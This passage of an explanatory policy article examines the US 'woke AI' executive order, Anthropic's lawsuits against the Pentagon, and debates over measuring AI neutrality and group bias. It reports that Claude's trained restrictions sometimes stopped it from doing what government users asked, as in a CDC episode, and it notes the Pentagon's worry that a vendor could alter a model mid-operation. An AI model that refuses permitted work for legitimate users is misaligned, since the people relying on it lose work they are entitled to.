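Nobody has tested these arguments against the order in court, but Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon involve similar ones. After the company refused to drop its two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, officials attacked its politics. On February 27, 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

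The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the other, from 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In the memo supporting the first designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

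Anthropic challenged the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's directives in California. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She found that Anthropic had spoken publicly on a matter of public concern, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech, and Lin found that it could not. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and the day after the designation Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a deal.

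Lin also rejected the claim that a contract dispute involves no protected speech, citing *Vullo*. She held that the *Pickering* test, which gives the government more room to restrict speech, did not apply because a ban on private companies' dealings with one another goes far beyond managing a contract. She thought the government would have lost under that test too. But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

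Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the 2018 law went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the government won 2–1 on September 25, 2026. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not over its support for AI regulation. The majority also found the security concern reasonable, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

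The two courts applied different laws to partly different actions, so both rulings can stand for now. But the courts disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin's explanation seems stronger for the government-wide ban and the boycott, since a disagreement over one Pentagon contract term cannot explain why every agency had to stop using Claude. The appeals court's explanation is more plausible for the Pentagon's own purchases, because the military had asked for that term before the dispute became public.

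The civil liberties groups that criticized the order backed Anthropic. The ACLU and CDT filed a joint brief for it in the appeals court, and FIRE and EFF filed one in California with the libertarian Cato Institute (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). Rozenshtein also filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court. He had always distinguished choosing a product from controlling a company's other speech, so his brief is consistent with his defense of the order.

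Both rulings leave an agency free to reject a model for its own use, so neither helps much in challenging the order as written. Lin's ruling would help a company that lost its contract over a public answer, because it shows that a judge may treat officials' own words as proof of retaliation. If a vendor lost its contract for refusing to sign a neutrality term, the appeals court's ruling would help the government. However, the term that Anthropic refused concerned what the military could do with Claude, and a court might be more suspicious of a term about which opinions a model could express.

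Both cases may continue. Lin barred the administration from enforcing the measures she had reviewed, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. In *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the Associated Press expected the government to fight her ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed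 rulings for the executive.

### Why nobody seems to have sued over the order

No company or advocacy group appears to have challenged the order itself in court. Lakier and Rozenshtein both expected this in 2025. Rozenshtein reasoned that a big AI company probably does not want to sue a customer from which it hopes to win enormous contracts. Anthropic did sue, but only after the government had cut it off. Users of public chatbots have less to lose, but they would have to show that the order caused a particular change in the answers they get. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show a sufficient link between that pressure and their injuries.

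Opponents have been more willing to sue over other conditions on federal money. In June 2026, 19 states and Washington, D.C., challenged a separate order, signed on March 26, that bars federal contractors from "racially discriminatory" DEI activities, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. In October, a Maryland judge hearing another challenge refused to block that order because the critics had not shown a likely violation of free speech, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

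In September the ACLU and other groups sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on behalf of researchers. They allege that NIH screens grants with a list of 235 keywords, including "equity", "gender" and "climate change", to find views the administration dislikes. The ACLU accepts that NIH may choose which topics to fund, but argues that NIH may not reject applicants for the views it expects them to express. A ruling could clarify the line that the justices left unclear in *Finley*. But it would apply only loosely to the AI order, because NIH pays scientists to publish research under their own names, while an agency that buys an LLM is mostly buying a tool for its staff.

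## Can an AI model be neutral, and would the order weaken work on bias?

The First Amendment leaves agencies fairly free to choose the AI models their own staff use, so a lot depends on the standard they apply. Supporters and critics of the order both say they want less biased models, but they often mean different things by bias, which can refer to factual errors, group bias or political slant. A model shows group bias when it stereotypes people or treats them worse because of race, sex or another trait, and political slant when its answers lean toward one party or ideology. Reducing one of these problems can leave the other two unchanged or make them worse.

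### What should a picture of a judge look like?

EFF reports that over 90% of AI-generated images of judges showed men, although women make up 34% of American judges. EFF does not date these figures, but they match a test Bloomberg published in 2023 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so they describe an old model.

If a user asks such a model for a hundred pictures of "a judge", no single picture of a male judge is false. Any error appears only across the whole set, and identifying it requires deciding how many of the hundred should be women.

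The model produces fewer than ten women if its developer leaves it alone. Calling that result neutral overlooks the developer's earlier choice of training images, and a set with so few women represents American courts poorly.

Thirty-four matched the courts when Bloomberg ran its test. This answer assumes that pictures should reflect the world as it is and that the user means the United States today. The accurate number for a courtroom in 1850 would be close to zero. Gemini's images of popes and Vikings did not reflect that kind of historical limit.

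Anyone who wants women to be fifty percent of the judges in pictures is assuming that pictures should not suggest that judging is a man's job. A publisher of children's textbooks might reasonably want such pictures, but the assumption is a view about how society should be, and many supporters of the order would call it DEI.

Moving from the model's own number to thirty-four reduces group bias and makes the pictures more accurate. EFF argues that efforts to reduce bias-induced errors make models more accurate, and it is right about this first step. Accuracy cannot justify moving on from thirty-four to fifty. The order's truth-seeking principle fits thirty-four best, so on a fair reading it would support some of the work that critics fear the order will end.

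The binding rule covers only LLMs, but the same choice arises when a chatbot writes a story about a judge or gives career advice. *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites a more recent analysis in which ChatGPT advised women to expect lower salaries than equally qualified men. If employers do pay women less, that advice may be realistic, but it also helps keep the gap in place. Salvaggio acknowledges that objecting to the advice assumes we want women and men to seek the same pay.

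### Can anyone specify neutrality?

When Trump signed the order, CDT called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, according to Axios. Two weeks later, CDT's Amy Winecoff and Chinmay Deshpande made the technical case in an article called *Anti-Woke AI is a Technical Mirage*. In their April comment on GSA's March draft, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026) repeated the article's conclusion that ideological neutrality is "neither technically definable nor measurable". They also complained that GSA had used phrases such as "scientific inquiry" and "objectivity" without explaining what a vendor must do, and that the draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming DEI as a disfavored viewpoint. GSA has since dropped both the neutrality demand and the reference to DEI from its clause, but the order still contains them.

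In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a coalition of civil rights groups that included the ACLU and Color of Change applied dictionary definitions of "ideological" and "partisan" to the clause. Under those definitions, they argued, it would keep federal models from reflecting Trump's own "America First" platform, or even free speech and equality before the law. Since no official would read the clause that way, somebody has to decide which ideas count as ideology, and the order names only one. The coalition accepted that stopping people from using AI as a partisan weapon is a legitimate goal.

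The objection also comes from outside the left. R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* describes neutrality and fairness as worthy goals that do not translate into easily enforced policies.

Salvaggio goes further, arguing that no AI system is unbiased. A language model reproduces whatever is most common in its training data, and a developer who corrects for this has to choose what to emphasize. This is true, but it proves less than he suggests, because some models can still be less biased than others. He also wants researchers to keep finding and reducing biases, which would be pointless if every output were equally biased.

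A developer can also approximate neutrality by having a model decline to take sides, set out the main positions, or give a view and label it as one. Each option has a drawback. A refusal withholds useful information, for instance, and a summary of "both sides" requires someone to decide which positions to include.

### Measuring neutrality by approval from both sides

The best reply to the claim that nobody can measure neutrality is a large experiment. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer by how people who disagree with one another react to it. For an issue with two sides, they score each side's average approval of an answer from 0 to 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap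 between the two scores. Without the frontier requirement, a useless refusal that annoyed both sides equally could count as neutral.

The researchers chose 20 disputes over values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions about them from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a "balanced" answer with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. 7,434 Americans each stated their positions on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

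| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer best met the definition on 60% of the issues. On average, it scored only 0.06 lower with each side than an answer arguing that side's own case, so most people did not much mind reading their opponents' arguments. Abortion was an exception, where balance lowered conservatives' approval by 26%. Grok's usual answers had almost no gap on average, but they reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues because other answers usually pleased both sides more.

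However, a falsehood that flattered both sides could score well, because the score measures approval, not truth. Stray and colleagues expect that opposing sides would rate false answers poorly, but they left out purely factual disputes and did not test this. Some people also reject balance itself. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

CDT's claim that neutrality is "neither definable nor measurable" is too strong, because the experiment shows that researchers can define it in a useful way and test for it. But neither Trump nor Vought adopted this definition or any other that a vendor could test against, so the complaint about the order's wording still holds. The definition is also in tension with the order's treatment of DEI, which was one of the issues in the experiment. A balanced answer gives a paragraph to the case for DEI, and an official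 who regards DEI as a dogma might object to that paragraph.

### How the order could weaken work on group bias

A developer that cannot tell what the government will count as ideological may cut back its work on group bias to be safe. Bellan (2025), in *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train*, reported for TechCrunch that Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, complained of a "pejorative pile of woke" into which the administration throws whatever it dislikes. EFF predicted that the order would force developers to undo their efforts to reduce bias.

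"There is no such thing as woke AI," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who directs the technology center of the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organizations. She expected worse health care, more refused home loans and more qualified candidates turned away from jobs, and called the order "a license to discriminate for profit". The order does not make discrimination legal, because a purchasing rule does not repeal civil rights law. Trump also lists discrimination by race or sex among the things he objects to in DEI.

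Her worry makes more sense as a point about incentives. GSA's March draft would have made vendors disclose whether they had configured a model to comply with rules other than federal ones, such as the European Union's AI Act or state laws. The civil rights coalition feared that vendors would remove protections against discrimination to have nothing to disclose, and asked GSA to exempt such protections.

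Many of the critics' examples come from systems the order does not cover. Stewart Gloster (2025), in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm*, points to a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned and to facial recognition that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Davis Canty (2025), in *The False Neutrality of Trump’s ‘Woke-Free’ AI Plan*, adds predictive policing and software that screens borrowers and tenants. Most of these are not LLMs. More relevantly, EFF reports that LLMs recommend more convictions, harsher sentences and less prestigious jobs for people of color. Federal agencies already use LLMs to deliver benefits and services, so a model with these faults could do real damage.

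Davis Canty's central argument does apply to LLMs. She writes that an algorithm told to ignore race and gender "silently reproduces existing patterns of discrimination". A model that is not given an applicant's race can often infer it from a name or a neighborhood, and a developer can discover the problem only by comparing results across groups. If companies came to see this comparison as political, they would stop finding errors that the truth-seeking principle requires them to fix.

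### Are fairness targets ideological too?

Some conservatives think the order does too little about this kind of work. In *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact*, Stefan Padfield, who works at a free-market think tank, wants Trump to name disparate impact, the legal theory that a policy can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Padfield argues that developers turn this theory into fairness metrics that penalize a hiring tool for choosing more white or Asian applicants, even when qualifications explain the difference. Developers then build racial preferences into the tool, he says, by adjusting it until the outcomes match.

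He has a point when a developer trades accuracy for equal outcomes, which is a political choice. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 40 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A perfect tool would pick those 60 people. If the developer requires the tool to select the same share of each group, it might pick 30 from each, rejecting 10 qualified people from the first group and accepting 10 unqualified people from the second.

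But many fairness tests do not require equal outcomes. A developer can instead check whether the tool makes mistakes equally often for both groups, and the perfect tool passes that test. The law does not require what Padfield describes either. An employer can defend a practice with unequal results by showing that the job requires it. The civil rights coalition points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into law, so a vendor who tests for it may just be complying with the law.

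The harder disagreement is over who counts as "qualified". The example assumed that the developer knows, but in practice a tool learns from past decisions, which may have been unfair. EFF cites policing software trained on arrest records. If officers patrolled Black neighborhoods more heavily, they made more arrests there, so software that predicts arrests accurately will still be misleading about where crime happens. The less reliable the records are, the stronger the critics' argument is relative to Padfield's.

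Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, question whether models should try to ignore identity. They asked GPT-4o to guess whether a man or a woman had written an angry review of a doctor. With ordinary instructions, it answered "woman" almost every time and was right on 53% of 200 reviews. When they told it to consider emotional expression and writing style, it was right on 62% of 400. Generalizations about men and women therefore carried some information, although using them risks stereotyping individuals. The researchers conclude that a model needs judgment about when identity matters, and that its developer must choose the values behind that judgment. They criticize the order, but their last point supports part of Padfield's argument, that work on group bias involves value choices.

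The Gemini episode is the best evidence that such choices can go wrong. Stewart Gloster calls it "a real design failure", and Salvaggio blames poor testing and an overcorrection for training data that otherwise produced mostly white people. Both deny that ideology was the cause, but Google had deliberately tuned the system toward diversity, and the result was less accurate. Stewart Gloster replies that developers can fix an overcorrection once the public notices it. That is a fair defense of Google, but supporters of the order could say that pressure from a large customer is one way to get such mistakes fixed.

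### What has changed so far

Some of what the critics fear began before Trump signed the order in July 2025, so the order cannot have caused it. In March, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies about past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. The administration was also plainly hostile to research on AI bias. By April, the standards branch of the Commerce Department had dropped AI fairness from its appeal to outside researchers and asked them to work on "reducing ideological bias". Trump had also cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on DEI, according to *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*, an Associated Press story in The New York Sun.

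Google uses a scale of skin tones by Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, to make cameras and image generators work better for people with dark skin. In April 2025, three months before the order, Monk told the AP that this work was "kind of DEI-immune" because Google wants to sell its products in India, China and Africa. But he thought companies could "absolutely" spend less on future projects as the political mood shifted (Times of India, *Tech's push to reduce AI bias faces new challenge*, 2025).

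There is little evidence since July 2025 on whether the order has weakened work on bias. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove DEI from its risk framework, and Stewart Gloster and Davis Canty both warned about the consequences within two weeks. Neither documents a revised framework, so the harm they expect from weaker standards is still a prediction. When the two coalitions wrote to GSA the following spring, they named no developer that had dropped a fairness safeguard because of the order.

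Dunivin and colleagues, who had interviewed several chatbots in November 2024, later found GPT-5 less politically forthright and Claude 4 less earnestly compassionate than the older versions. They call this observation anecdotal, and companies change a model's tone for many reasons. Stray and colleagues' results suggest no large political shift, since four of the five models still pleased liberals more than conservatives in 2026. These results reveal little about group bias, because a model can lean left on gun control and still favor men's résumés.

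### Who checks the models, and who steers them?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for safeguards on government AI, welcomes the aim of nonpartisan models but thinks Vought's memo is too weak to achieve it. She objects that vendors supply their own test scores and can tune their models to do well on popular tests. An earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but Vought's does not mention it. User complaints mostly go to the vendor, who decides whether to act. The memo is also lenient on existing contracts, and most of the leading developers already had them.

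Her main example is Grok. Her group and others told OMB that Grok broke the order's rules, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its doubts about the Holocaust death toll. Agencies kept using it. In September 2025, after Trump signed the order, xAI agreed to supply Grok to the government for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. This suggests the administration has not enforced neutrality evenly, though the deal came before Vought's memo. GSA's tests partly meet Hickok's demand for outside checks, but they screen for "ideological content", a phrase the civil rights coalition called too broad to mean anything.

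Stronger enforcement would also give more power to whoever interprets the rule. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the order's ambiguity "pulls all the power to decide what's acceptable into the administration", according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025).

Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They report that Chinese regulators make developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They do not name the order, but they list American pressure over DEI as a milder case of political steering, alongside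 Musk's changes to Grok.

Neil Chilson rejects the comparison with China. In The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), he said that nothing in the order specifies what a model must or must not produce, and that a ban on encoding partisan judgments is "the exact opposite of the Chinese requirement". He is largely right about the order's text, and its disclosure option resembles the transparency that Ball and Hackemann recommend. Their argument also applies to developers with progressive aims, who use the same methods.

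Ball and Hackemann doubt that any model can be fully neutral, so they want users to have several competing models to choose from, as readers do with newspapers. Trump's February 2026 instruction to agencies to stop using Claude worked against that goal. *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem*, a 2026 commentary in Nextgov, pointed out that the instruction removed a model that had made "significant strides" toward the neutrality the administration wanted.
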